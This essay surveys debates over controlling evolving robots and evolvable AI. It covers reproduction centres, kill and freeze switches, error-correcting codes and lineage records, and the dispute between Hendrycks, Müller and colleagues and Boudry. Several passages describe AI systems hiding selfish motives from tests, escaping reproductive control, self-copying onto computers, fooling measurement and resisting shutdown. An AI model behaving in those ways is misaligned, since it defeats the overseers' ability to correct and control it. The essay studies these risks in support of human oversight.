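The main argument for putting control at the point of reproduction is that a robot influences later generations only if something copies its genotype. A robot may survive every flood, or learn to hide from the people who come to collect it, but if no factory builds its offspring, those traits disappear when it wears out. Whoever decides which genotypes become new robots can override the environment, the fitness formula and the robots' own choice of mates. People can therefore give up control over all three, as long as no robot reproduces without their permission.

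Controlling the fitness score gives people less power over evolving robots than controlling reproduction does, as the drift towards simple machines in Lipson and Pollack's program showed. A person who had to approve each new robot could have stopped that drift, whatever its cause, if they had noticed it.

Human control over reproduction depends more on who authorises the robots than on who builds them. An automatic factory is under human control if it builds only what people have authorised, but technicians who assemble every robot by hand lack control if they cannot refuse a genotype.

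### What an evolving population could do

In their 2021 paper, Eiben and colleagues apply this approach to physical robots and name three risks: multiplication, maladaptation and domination.

Multiplication is uncontrolled population growth. Robots that reproduce quickly could use up a region's space, energy or raw materials even if each one is harmless. Eiben and colleagues compare this to a plague of locusts, which can eat the crops across a vast area and leave people to starve.

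Maladaptation occurs when robots evolve a trait that helps with their task but harms people. Robots that need stones might take houses apart to get them, and in the extreme case robots might injure people who get in their way. Selection for a task depends only on how a trait affects that task, so it can favour harmful behaviour that nobody wanted.

Domination would mean that robots become the leading "species" although nobody selected them for it. They might understand situations better than people do, be stronger, or just be more stable and consistent, and end up arranging people's lives. The paper compares them to a parent who decides where a child may go. The robots might mean well and hurt nobody, but people would lose some autonomy.

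None of this requires human-level intelligence. Eiben and colleagues think that robots about as intelligent as animals could do significant harm because they have bodies. They also think that many simple robots might cooperate, as ants and wasps do, on things that none could do alone.

Control over reproduction directly limits the number of robots, and it can remove a harmful trait from later generations once somebody has recognised it. It offers much less protection against domination, because people who had come to rely on the robots' judgement would have to decide to stop making them.

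### The reproduction centre

The main measure is a reproduction centre, the only facility where new robots can be made. Robots may live, work and perhaps choose mates elsewhere. Its staff know how many robots exist, can limit how many they make each day, and can test each new one before it leaves the centre.

A daily quota prevents the population from growing exponentially, however well the robots are adapted to their surroundings. If a centre builds two robots a day, as Eiben's figures would allow, and each lasts a year on average, the population levels off at about 730, when as many robots wear out each day as the centre makes. If instead every robot could copy itself once a month, and none broke down, a single robot would become 4,096 within a year and more than 16 million within two.

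The centre also lets people intervene before a robot is built. When two robots mate, they first produce only a file. Eiben and colleagues suggest that staff could examine this "robotic zygote" and destroy it if it fails a safety test. Designers already check whether a body can be built and can operate, and a safety check could happen at the same point. Rejecting a file wastes no parts and endangers nobody. An inspector could easily see that a robot would carry a blade, but would find it harder to see what an evolved controller would do with the blade.

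In embodied evolution, only the robots' control code reproduces, so their behaviour could go on evolving even if the centre never built another robot. To control evolution completely, the centre would have to authorise new code as well as new bodies. Eiben and colleagues do not state this explicitly, but their argument requires it for any fleet whose robots can reprogram each other.

### Two switches

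A kill switch was proposed before the reproduction centre became part of this debate. In *Evolution of Things*, Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues (2011) worried about "runaway evolution", meaning uncontrolled population growth, possibly with new and unwanted features. They considered keeping all such experiments in secure isolation, as laboratories do with dangerous germs. But isolation would defeat the purpose of robots meant to live among people, such as artificial pets, or of tiny medical robots inside a patient. For these cases they proposed a kill switch that would let human supervisors shut the system down whenever they thought it necessary.

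They also proposed a freeze switch, which stops evolution but leaves the existing robots working. It is mainly for use when evolution has succeeded, rather than in emergencies. Once a population has the properties people wanted, more evolution can only change it, perhaps for the worse. The difficult part is deciding when to use the switch, so the 2011 paper defines it as the ability to recognise that the robots are good enough as well as the ability to stop their evolution.

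In a 2012 paper, Eiben and colleagues repeated both proposals and pointed to attempts in synthetic biology to build kill switches into living cells, for example with "suicide genes". They warned that evolution might find a way round such a switch, and called this the "Jurassic Park problem".

By 2021 the term "kill switch" had changed meaning. The kill switch in the reproduction centre halts evolution by shutting down reproduction, so it is closer to what the 2011 paper called a freeze switch. In the example above, where robots live for a year on average, closing the centre would leave about 730 robots working outside that day and a shrinking number for a long time afterwards. If those robots were taking houses apart, people would also need a way to stop each of them. Anyone who promises a kill switch should therefore specify whether it stops existing robots or only prevents new ones from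 being made.

### Ingredients and built-in values

A person or a robot might build a robot outside the centre. Eiben and colleagues consider this very unlikely but suggest a second barrier against it. Robots could depend on a vital ingredient that only people supply. A robot that escaped the centre's control could then have working offspring only if it also found another source of the ingredient.

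People currently control robot reproduction without trying, because no 3D printer can make a complete robot. Eiben and colleagues expect printers to overcome this limitation. If that happens, designers who want to keep human control will have to deliberately make the robots depend on something they cannot make or find themselves.

Another measure is value loading, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested for AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). Designers would give the robot goals or tendencies that keep it from pursuing anything dangerous to people. An evolving robot might, for instance, have no goal of reproducing independently, and so would not "revolt" against the centre.

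An inherited value can mutate like any other trait, so Eiben and colleagues want staff to verify the values again in every newborn robot before it leaves the centre. They also call for technology that combines unchangeable values with adaptable features. One way to do this might be to leave the values out of the genotype and have the centre install the same protected software in each robot. Mutation could then not change the values directly, although a new body or controller might still change how a robot acts on them.

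It is uncertain whether any of these barriers would last through many generations of selection, and Eiben and colleagues themselves compare maintaining them to an arms race.

### Evolvable AI and the demand for complete control

The strictest version of this view comes from a paper about AI in general. Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in *PNAS* in April 2026. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In the abstract, they argue that such systems may soon emerge from current trends in AI, including AI that acts on its own and AI that has a body.

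The three scientists distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They conclude from biology and decades of experiments with evolving computer programs that an open environment reliably produces cheats, parasites and deceivers, even when the systems in it are very simple. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more complex than itself. It adds that AI systems use some of the same resources as people, so a population that copied itself efficiently would eventually take resources that people need to live.

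Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that the long history of animal breeding doesn't show that breeding AI would be safe. Farmers have kept control of their animals for thousands of years, but they selected for traits such as milk or wool, which don't affect whether people can decide which animals mate. Domestication even made animals easier to control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which makes a system better able to deceive people and to escape. Nobody has bred an animal to be more intelligent than people, as The NESS (2026), a blog by a sceptics' society, points out, so farming offers no precedent for this.

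Breeders may also not know what they are breeding. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. For instance, if a system does something disastrous once every 10,000 hours on average, a 100-hour test will miss it about 99 times out of 100. Müller and colleagues add that usefulness trades off against controllability, so a breeder who always keeps the most useful system may give up some control each time.

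The demand for complete control rests on how selection works. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help the population escape. An antibiotic that kills nearly all the bacteria in a patient leaves the resistant ones to found the next generation. Similarly, a reproduction centre that blocks nearly every unauthorised copy gives a large advantage to the one lineage that can get past it, because the quota no longer limits that lineage. With the figures used above, a single escaped robot that copied itself monthly would have more descendants after ten months than the centre's entire population, so even a 1% failure rate could defeat the quota. According to the release, human control over the reproduction of AI therefore has to be centralised, "absolute and complete".

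The abstract also recommends changing selection pressures so that deception and loss of control bring no advantage, and treating variants of AI models as genetic material, presumably with rules on who may store, alter and pass them on. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the two scenarios useful but object that regulators could not apply them yet. A regulator would need a measurable way to tell when an AI system has become evolvable enough to need such controls. This is less of a problem with physical robots, because a facility that builds robots from inherited files is easy to recognise.

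People disagree about how soon AI could become dangerous in this way. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI is not about to go feral* (2026), replies that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Müller and colleagues answer with the precautionary principle, arguing that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. But they quote the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says only that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective" measures. For robots, that is enough to justify the centre, because they need a factory in any case and requiring permission to use it costs little. It is a weaker justification for absolute control over software, which people can copy on any suitable computer.

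### What depends on copying software

The evidence for an imminent danger is almost entirely about software. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they broke into computers and installed copies of themselves. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but think the abilities make the ecosystem scenario possible. A robot's controller might spread this way, though its body could not.

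Their argument about speed also depends partly on software. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that AI could pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design, whereas organisms have to wait for a useful mutation. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the biologist Rob Brooks compares this to bacteria that acquire resistance by taking up genes from unrelated bacteria. An AI system might work out what it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides it and add that code to its own. Robots could acquire controllers in this way, and a program could redesign their genotypes just as quickly, but someone would still have to build each new body before it could be tested.

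The claim that breeding for intelligence undermines control applies to only some robots. Selecting a chassis for the placement of its wheels is much like selecting cattle for milk. Selecting robots to work alone in remote places is a harder case. The robots that do best there may be the ones that depend least on people for repairs, power and instructions, all of which people could otherwise use to control them.

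Other parts of the argument do not depend on software. The bacteria and insects that became resistant to antibiotics and pesticides are physical organisms, so imperfect control should select for escape in robots too. This would happen more slowly, because each robot tested is one opportunity for an escape to evolve, and a centre that makes 730 robots a year provides far fewer opportunities than a colony of bacteria. Rare failures are probably a worse problem in hardware, where nobody can run thousands of copies of a test at once. Robots also compete with people for materials and space at least as much as software does.

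The argument for controlling reproduction is in one respect stronger for physical robots than for AI in general, because their reproduction depends on factories, which people already control. The same fact makes the danger less urgent. Both points would change if small, widely available machines could build complete robots.

### Replication without heritable change

A stricter proposal would let machines reproduce but not evolve. Evolution needs differences that offspring inherit. If every machine carries exactly the same specification, some may still survive while others break down, but the survivors' offspring will be no different from those the others would have had.

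This proposal first became prominent in nanotechnology, where people worried that microscopic machines might copy themselves without limit, a scenario known as grey goo. In February 1999 the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a workshop in Monterey, California. Participants included Eric Drexler and Ralph Merkle, two of the best-known advocates of machines that build with single molecules. The workshop led to voluntary guidelines, although no such replicator existed. The June 2000 version states that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. It also discourages evolution within self-replicating manufacturing systems and calls for any replicated information to be error-free. The institute was still revising the text in April 2006, when Jacobstein (2006) published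 a sixth draft, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*.

Ellery and Eiben (2019), in *To evolve or not to evolve*, applied the idea to larger machines. Ellery had been working on a self-replicating machine that would build infrastructure on the Moon cheaply from local materials. To keep such machines under control, Ellery and Eiben would stop them from evolving by protecting their instructions with error detection and correction coding, a standard technique in computing and communications.

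Error correction works by storing more digits than the message needs, so that accidental changes can be detected and corrected. In the simplest form, a machine stores each binary digit three times and takes a majority vote whenever it makes a copy. If a specification has a million digits and the copying process gets one stored digit in a million wrong, an unprotected copy would contain one error on average, and about 63% of offspring would carry at least one mutation. With the vote, a digit comes out wrong only if at least two of its three versions are wrong, which has a probability of about three in a trillion. Only about one offspring in 330,000 would then differ from its parent. Real codes give better protection with fewer extra digits. The machine has to correct errors every time it copies, since otherwise they would build up until the vote failed.

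The Foresight guidelines suggest that a replicator carrying its own blueprint should encrypt it so that any copying error scrambles the whole blueprint, making the mutant impossible to build. Error correction has a similar effect, but it works by repairing the mutation before it can matter.

Ellery and Eiben would also fix the weights of the machines' neural networks, the numbers that determine how the machines respond to what they sense. The machines could not then learn while they work, so they would have no acquired skills to pass on. They would not be allowed to transmit to one another either. The stated purpose of this ban is to keep them from pooling computing power, but it would also stop them from exchanging code.

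Error correction does not limit the number of machines, because identical machines can multiply as fast as varied ones. Ellery and Eiben therefore combine it with two kill switches. One relies on the machines' need for tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium and on the supply of these metals at the lunar south pole. Presumably, people could halt replication by cutting off access to them. This kill switch is an example of the ingredient control that Eiben and colleagues recommended two years later.

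The bar on evolution also has gaps. Coding protects the specification against accidental changes, but a person or program that deliberately rewrites it can give the new version valid extra digits. Coding also protects only the file, so if one machine's tools make the next machine's tools, a misaligned part could perhaps pass a defect down the generations without changing a digit.

How much people lose under the bar depends on what the machines are for. Ellery's machines have a known job in a known place, so copying one good design may be enough. Many other uses may not require replication at all. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, argues that medical devices made in a controlled environment and put into the patient would be simpler, smaller and more efficient than devices that also had to copy themselves. It also says that regulators would probably never approve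 a device that could replicate, evolve or mutate inside the body.

But this was one of the uses Eiben and colleagues had in mind in 2011, when they imagined medical robots that would adapt to a particular patient's body within hours. Eiben's colony on an unfamiliar planet needs evolution even more. If a fixed design got stuck in the local sand, every new copy would get stuck too, and with fixed neural weights none of them could learn a better way to walk. People could redesign the robot and send the new file to every machine, but the colony would then adapt only as fast as people far away could find and fix the problem. Letting the robots evolve there was supposed to avoid that delay.

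## The case that human selection is control enough

Some philosophers think that evolving machines will not turn against people as long as people keep choosing which ones to copy, as farmers and dog breeders do. They conclude that the machines need neither absolute, centralised control nor a ban on evolution. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make this case for AI in general in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They are replying to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who expects evolution to make AI selfish even if its developers want the opposite.

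### Why Hendrycks expects selfish machines

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes or living things. AI systems meet all three, because developers build many different systems, base new versions on old ones, and copy the successful ones more.

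Hendrycks next argues that natural selection tends to favour selfishness, which he defines as behaviour that spreads an individual's own information, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour requires no bad intentions. A cuckoo that leaves its eggs in another bird's nest has more time to find food and so lays more eggs. Similarly, suppose a company runs two AI systems, one easy to switch off and one so bound up with daily operations that switching it off would disrupt them. The second will probably last longer and influence later systems more, even if nobody designed it to be hard to remove.

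Hendrycks thinks the people who appear to be selecting AI systems have little real choice. A company that turns down the most effective system loses business to a competitor that accepts it. Developers who remove selfish traits from their systems may make them less competitive, while others keep building selfish ones. Hendrycks therefore sees no useful distinction between artificial and natural selection in this case, and concludes that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

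### Domestication and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. But the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so dog breeding meets them as well as evolution in the wild does. The evidence that selection produces selfish creatures comes mostly from the wild, where selection is blind. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in the broad sense to show that it applies to AI, then in the narrow sense of blind selection to predict the result.

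When people select deliberately, the result depends on their purpose. Breeders made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from mating. Other breeders produced fighting dogs because they wanted them. Boudry and Friederich call both kinds domesticated, and they would say the same of a weapon that an army bred to be as lethal as possible. They claim that machines will not acquire a drive for survival or dominance by default when people with foresight choose which ones reproduce, but they do not claim that domesticated machines are safe.

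Biologists usually judge how domesticated a species is by how much people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. An animal that escapes and breeds without people has gone feral. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is still domesticated by this test, because people decide which systems to develop, release and discard. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

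### Darwinian spaces

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 2009 that populations can be more or less Darwinian. He placed them in an abstract "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, whether small changes in a design usually make small differences to its success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. The cells of a human body are a marginal case. They vary, pass on their features and multiply at different rates, but *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* reports the view that they are not a typical Darwinian population.

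Boudry and Friederich add further dimensions, including whether inheritance comes only from parents or also from unrelated contemporaries, and whether change comes in small steps or large leaps. They consider the most important dimension to be how far an intelligent agent directs the process. An agent can direct the variation, by working out which changes to try, or the selection, by deciding which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich think directing the selection matters more.

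Most AI software is far from the typical Darwinian case on nearly all these dimensions. Engineers borrow ideas from competitors, redesign systems from scratch, and have some idea of what a change will do. Evolving robots are much closer to the Darwinian case. In the standard evolutionary loop, mutation and recombination are random, and a child inherits from one or two parents. Almost the only difference between a robot breeding farm and evolution in the wild is that people choose the parents. If they stopped choosing, the process would have little foresight left, whereas engineers would still decide what changes to try in most AI software.

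### Competition, opacity and deception

Boudry and Friederich answer Hendrycks's point about competition by citing aviation and nuclear power, two competitive industries that became safer. Competition favours whatever customers, regulators and courts reward, and air passengers care a great deal about safety. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

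Supporters of this view admit that AI is harder to regulate than a nuclear reactor, which can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways. Engineers understand much less of what happens inside an AI system than inside a reactor. But for most of history, breeders selected deliberately without knowing anything about genes. Their selection was still deliberate even when it produced nasty surprises, such as potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

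An intelligent system might also work out what its designers want and hide its selfish motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would have to be selfish already, so its deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For evolution to be the cause, selfishness would have to grow a little in each generation without the designers ever noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that. One possible reason is that designers can select only against the selfishness they can see, so selection favours both systems that lack it and systems that hide it. How much this matters depends on how well the designers' tests detect hidden selfishness.

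Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger if people stopped selecting them and they copied themselves unsupervised, competing for computing time and money. They illustrate this with a scenario from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which the military tries to breed the ultimate soldier. Millions of robots fight for control of a factory inside a huge walled park, and the winners program its 3D printers to make their offspring. Boudry and Friederich expect such a contest, over many generations, to produce machines that may seek dominance and aggressively resist being switched off. People built the wall and the factory in this scenario, but they no longer choose which robots reproduce.

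### Many breeders with different aims

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made much the same distinction in April 2026 between their breeder and ecosystem scenarios, but they found the comparison with domestication too reassuring. Boudry answered in an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and condensed it into a letter to *PNAS*, *Domesticated, not feral*. The three scientists replied in *PNAS* in July, and Boudry responded again in *What Does AI Want?*

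One of their objections, which Boudry quotes at length, is that domestication requires central control. Anyone can copy and modify an AI model whose developer has published its weights. Users, hobbyists and competitors then influence which versions spread, and the process looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if the original company selects for docility, a platform may later select for whatever holds people's attention, and criminals may select for the ability to attack computers.

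Boudry replies that farming was never centralised either. Thousands of people who did not coordinate, and often had no plan, produced the crop varieties and dog breeds of the Middle Ages. People with different aims bred dogs for different traits, so a variety of selectors should make it less likely that all AI systems end up selfish. An AI that criminals breed for fraud does real harm, but the harm comes from the human purpose it serves and not from blind evolution. Cigarettes designed to be addictive serve the tobacco company's purpose in the same way.

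This is partly right. People with bad purposes are still selecting, and it makes sense to hold them responsible. But breeders' different aims cancel out only for traits on which they disagree. A trait that helps a system spread under every breeder, such as being easy to copy or hard to remove, can become common even though none of them chose it. When there are many breeders, the most careless one also determines whether a lineage escapes. Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose.

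### Selecting for intelligence

Boudry cites chess computers to counter the argument that breeding for cognitive ability erodes control in a way that breeding for milk does not. Developers have selected chess computers for ability for decades, and they now play far better than any grandmaster, but they are no harder to control. Boudry argues that a desire to survive or dominate does not come with ability. Someone has to program it, or it has to arise through thousands of generations of blind selection.

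The example shows that a machine can have an ability without a corresponding motive. It is weaker evidence about control, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, and no move affects whether anyone copies the program. A robot selected to work alone for months has to find sources of energy, avoid damage and decide when to ignore an obstacle. Some of these abilities would also help it avoid people who came to collect it.

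In their July reply, Müller and colleagues moved the argument to deception. They say that deception gives a system leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training, and that the system could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including replication with heritable variation. Boudry responds that AI models only appear to deceive. A moth with misleading wing markings deceives in the biological sense, although it intends nothing, because moths with better markings leave more offspring. A language model's future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone while in use.

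A misleading system can do harm even if it has nothing to gain, as Boudry partly concedes. An operator who believes its false report may hand over access to a factory. The distinction is also little reassurance about evolving robots, because selection acts on them as it does on the moth. Their genotypes spread or disappear depending on how well the robots score, so a feature that led people or instruments to overrate them would spread. It could be as simple as a gait that an overhead camera measures as faster than it is.

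### What would happen after an escape

Both sides expect imperfect attempts at eradication to select for machines that are harder to eradicate. People have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox, and Boudry thinks feral AI would be about as hard to eradicate. Müller and colleagues include the collapse of human society among the possible results.

Boudry expects a lasting contest between people and feral AI systems, like the one with computer viruses. A new virus gives its author a temporary advantage, but defenders catch up long before every computer is infected. Decades of this have produced no real catastrophe. In nature, parasites and predators rarely wipe out the species they feed on. Human hunters did wipe out some large animals, but Boudry points out that those animals had no intelligent defenders, whereas people would have obedient AI systems to hunt the feral ones.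 The contest would end in disaster only if a feral system improved itself too fast for anyone to respond, which Boudry considers very implausible.

The comparison with computer viruses is less reassuring than it seems, because people write the new versions. Boudry and Friederich list most computer viruses as only marginally Darwinian, since they copy themselves without mutating or recombining. Defenders have shown that they can keep up with human programmers, but they have rarely faced a virus that was itself evolving. Drug-resistant bacteria are a closer parallel. Over decades of efforts to control them, they have killed many people but have not ended civilisation.

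Escaped robots would probably start at a disadvantage. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have gone feral, notes that domestication can reduce an organism's ability to live in the wild, though many escaped populations have done well. A robot bred on a farm with charging points and spare parts would find neither in a forest. People could also see it and pick it up, which they can't do with a file. On the other hand, defenders can protect millions of computers with one update, but they would have to find the robots one at a time.

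### How near the danger is

In their original paper, Müller and colleagues wrote that some current methods are moving towards an ecosystem scenario. Their most striking example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which stores a collection of AI agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Through this process, the system also gets better at writing code to improve itself. Boudry replies that people chose the programming problems used as tests, so people still determine which agents have descendants. A real ecosystem is more like Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without anyone scoring them. Tierra evolved parasites, and then parasites of those parasites, but only within a closed environment.

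Tierra supports Boudry's argument that an ecosystem scenario looks quite unlike present AI development. But it also shows that parasitism can evolve in very simple programs that have no drive to dominate anyone. Boudry's estimate that such a drive would take thousands of generations to evolve is therefore a poor guide to when trouble would start.

The original paper also asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry called this overblown, because the lineage of the virus behind COVID-19 had been selected in wild animals for an immensely long time, while AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that the possible routes for a new animal disease to reach people were known before the pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and expects it to be just as hard to foresee which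 feral AI systems would cause trouble.

Müller and colleagues point out that AI companies disclose little and that progress can speed itself up, so forecasts of timing should be cautious. They also note that Hendrycks, who has a background in AI development, and their own team, which includes a leading theorist of evolution, have similar intuitions about the danger. They call for immediate regulation, based on the precautionary principle.

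Boudry objects that this principle covers the risks of a technology but not the harm of going without it. Denmark and other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine during the pandemic for fear of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine. But Boudry allows that catastrophic and irreversible risks may call for a special rule, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Both sides would therefore prohibit unsupervised replication, and they disagree about how much control people need over systems that still depend on people to reproduce.

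### Robots as domesticated animals

Robot breeding, Type 1 in Eiben's classification, fits the idea of domestication very well. People choose the parents, make the offspring, and can stop at any time. Type 3 fits almost as well, because people still decide which robots reproduce. Type 2 is closer to the house cat, in that technicians build the robots, as owners feed and shelter their cats, but survival determines which genotypes the technicians build.

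Type 4 has no human selector by design. Eiben's planetary colony would count as feral from its first generation, except for the preference for hard-working mates that its founders programmed into it. An AI system could perhaps select in place of humans. Boudry and Friederich point out that such selection would not be blind, but people would then depend on the AI's criteria instead of their own. Their argument therefore supports robot breeding and gives a reason to avoid Type 4, unless someone can still refuse to build a robot.

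Even on a breeding farm, people do not do all the selecting. Darwin called it "unconscious selection" when people changed a breed without meaning to, and the mother robot's bias towards bodies that were easy to assemble is similar. Human selection can also cause harm when it works as intended. Eiben and colleagues imagine robots, selected for a task that people set, taking houses apart for the stones. These robots are neither selfish nor feral, so the domestication argument does not rule them out. Human selection may therefore be enough to prevent an evolved drive for dominance but not enough for meaningful human control.

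The physical facts support Boudry on timing. Robots still cannot reproduce in the wild, because their offspring need ready-made parts. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024) notes that researchers in the field still design the replicator by hand. Blind selection would also be slow. At Eiben's twelve hours per body, a single facility would need about 137 years to build a thousand generations of 100 robots.

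Controllers, unlike bodies, could evolve quickly. By Eiben's estimates, 100 existing robots working in parallel could get through a thousand generations of controllers in under a day. If the robots exchanged code among themselves without a person choosing between versions, their behaviour could go feral even while every body still came from a factory. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry list AI that writes code for robots among the trends that worry them. Boudry's timing advantage therefore applies only to robot bodies, and only in fleets where people also control the software.

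### What would change minds

Boudry and Friederich have said fairly clearly that it would count against their view if a trait such as selfishness built up over many generations while the selectors were trying to remove it. Staff at a breeding farm could look for this by recording how readily each generation comes when called back, stops on command and reports its data, while at first selecting only for the job. If obedience fell as ability rose, and kept falling after the staff began to select for it, Müller and colleagues would be right that breeding for ability erodes control. If obedience stayed level over hundreds of generations of increasingly capable robots, that would be much better evidence for Boudry's view than chess computers are.

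The dispute about many breeders could be tested in a similar way. Several groups could breed robots separately for different jobs and then compare the results. Boudry would expect the robots to diverge, as dog breeds did. If every group's robots turned out to be unusually hard to switch off, having many selectors would offer less protection than Boudry thinks.

A cheap machine that could build complete robots would affect the timing most. A fleet whose controllers spread without human approval would matter sooner, because it needs no new manufacturing technology. Rana and Singh want regulators to add an "evolvability risk assessment" to their existing checks. The assessment would examine the whole system around an AI model, not just the model. For robots, it would have to cover the radio link between the robots as well as the factory.

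## The case for approving changes against fixed limits

Regulators normally approve a finished machine, but a robot population that keeps evolving never produces one. Some researchers and lawmakers would therefore have people approve each change before it takes effect, or decide in advance which changes to allow and let evolution continue within that range. Neither approach would require stopping evolution, as Ellery and Eiben wanted, or having people choose the parents, as on a breeding farm.

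The limits need to stay fixed while the robots change, because small losses add up if inspectors only compare each generation with the one before. Suppose an inspector accepts any new robot whose stopping distance is at most 1% longer than its parent's. After 70 generations, the robots could need twice the distance to stop. An inspector who held every robot to the same maximum would have refused these robots long before that.

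### Recognising a system that evolves

Regulators first need to know which systems to treat this way. The "evolvability risk assessment" that Rana and Singh proposed in *PNAS* in July 2026 looks for five properties:

1. The system can copy itself or start new instances without a person.
2. Something persists and passes on, such as prompts, memories, tools, code or rules of behaviour.
3. The system has ways to produce variation, for example by rewriting itself or merging models.
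4. Something selects among the variants. It may be a reward or a benchmark, but also sales, users' attention, survival or success at evading removal.
5. The system can act on the world through web browsers, cloud computers, robots or an organisation's procedures.

Rana and Singh wrote the list for AI agents, and mention robots only as something an agent might control. The list also works for robots that evolve themselves, such as those built by Brodbeck and colleagues' mother robot. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful comparison, HexaAnything. This AI agent operates robots, including one with two arms, by writing programs and revising them when something goes wrong.

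| Property | Mother robot | HexaAnything |
|---|---|---|
| **New instances** | Yes. The arm builds each robot, though people take the old ones apart. | No. Each version replaces the last. |
| **Inheritance** | Yes, through the genotype. | Yes. Revised programs and tools pass to the next version. |
| **Variation** | Mutation and recombination. | The agent's own revisions. |
| **Selection** | Speed, and unintentionally ease of assembly. | Tests that each revision has to pass. |
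| **Access to the world** | A small test area in a laboratory. | Cameras, robot arms and software tools. |

The mother robot has a complete evolutionary loop but could hardly hurt anyone, while HexaAnything can do much more in the world but has no population. A regulator would therefore learn little about the danger by counting properties. The first four properties together show whether a system evolves, and the fifth gives some idea of how much that matters.

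Rana and Singh don't specify how many properties a system must have before controls apply, or how to measure any of them. This is the same weakness they found in the breeder and ecosystem scenarios.

### Lineage records and release thresholds

Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering the agents' instructions, memories, tool libraries, merged models, settings and reward models (the programs that score behaviour during training). For robots, the equivalent would be a record of each robot's genotype, parents and controller, and the fitness formula used when it was selected.

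Recording the formula as well as the family tree would make it easier to hold someone to account. If the records show which formula favoured a dangerous trait and who approved it, an investigator can trace the robot back to a human decision, though the person who made that decision may not have understood the formula's effects.

The letter then sets thresholds for release. An agent may not obtain cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision. It must run in a closed environment, and an independent log must record its high-risk actions. Every variant needs a digital signature that people can revoke. The agent must also pass predefined shutdown tests that check whether it still accepts correction in conditions unlike those in training.

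Some of these measures also apply to machines that need a factory. The ban on obtaining cloud computing would become a ban on ordering parts or factory time. A factory could refuse to build from an unsigned genotype, and a robot could reject an unsigned controller. Revoking a signature would stop new copies at once, but someone would still have to collect the robots already in the forest. A closed environment is harder to arrange for robots meant to work outdoors, and could be used only while they are being bred and tested.

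Most of the thresholds are plain prohibitions or requirements, which makes them easy to audit. The letter contains no data on whether they would work.

### Approving each update

Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, work out approval by update in more detail. Their survey covers human-shaped robots that keep learning after delivery. These robots do not reproduce, so "evolution" here means lasting changes to a single robot. The approval problem is still much the same, since nobody can certify a behaviour that does not exist yet. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that approval should apply to the update, not to each action or to the robot as first sold.

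In their scheme, a proposed update goes through a series of checks, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources. The first limits how far one update may change the robot, so that people can detect and reverse a bad one. The limit tightens when the robot's model of itself is uncertain. A robot with a new gripper, for example, may make only small corrections to its grasp until it has more experience with the gripper. The update then runs in a simulator. The next check makes sure that no protected safety skill has got worse, even if overall performance has improved. The last check compares the robot's goals with what its operators and users want. Throughout, people can pause the process, return the robot to an earlier state, and lock components that no update may touch.

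Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that enforces the rule on protected skills. In a related approach, HexaAnything adds a revision to the next version only after tests that include a check for lost abilities. According to Gao and colleagues, the program that verifies results is separate from the model that proposed the action, because a model that checked its own work would confirm its own errors.

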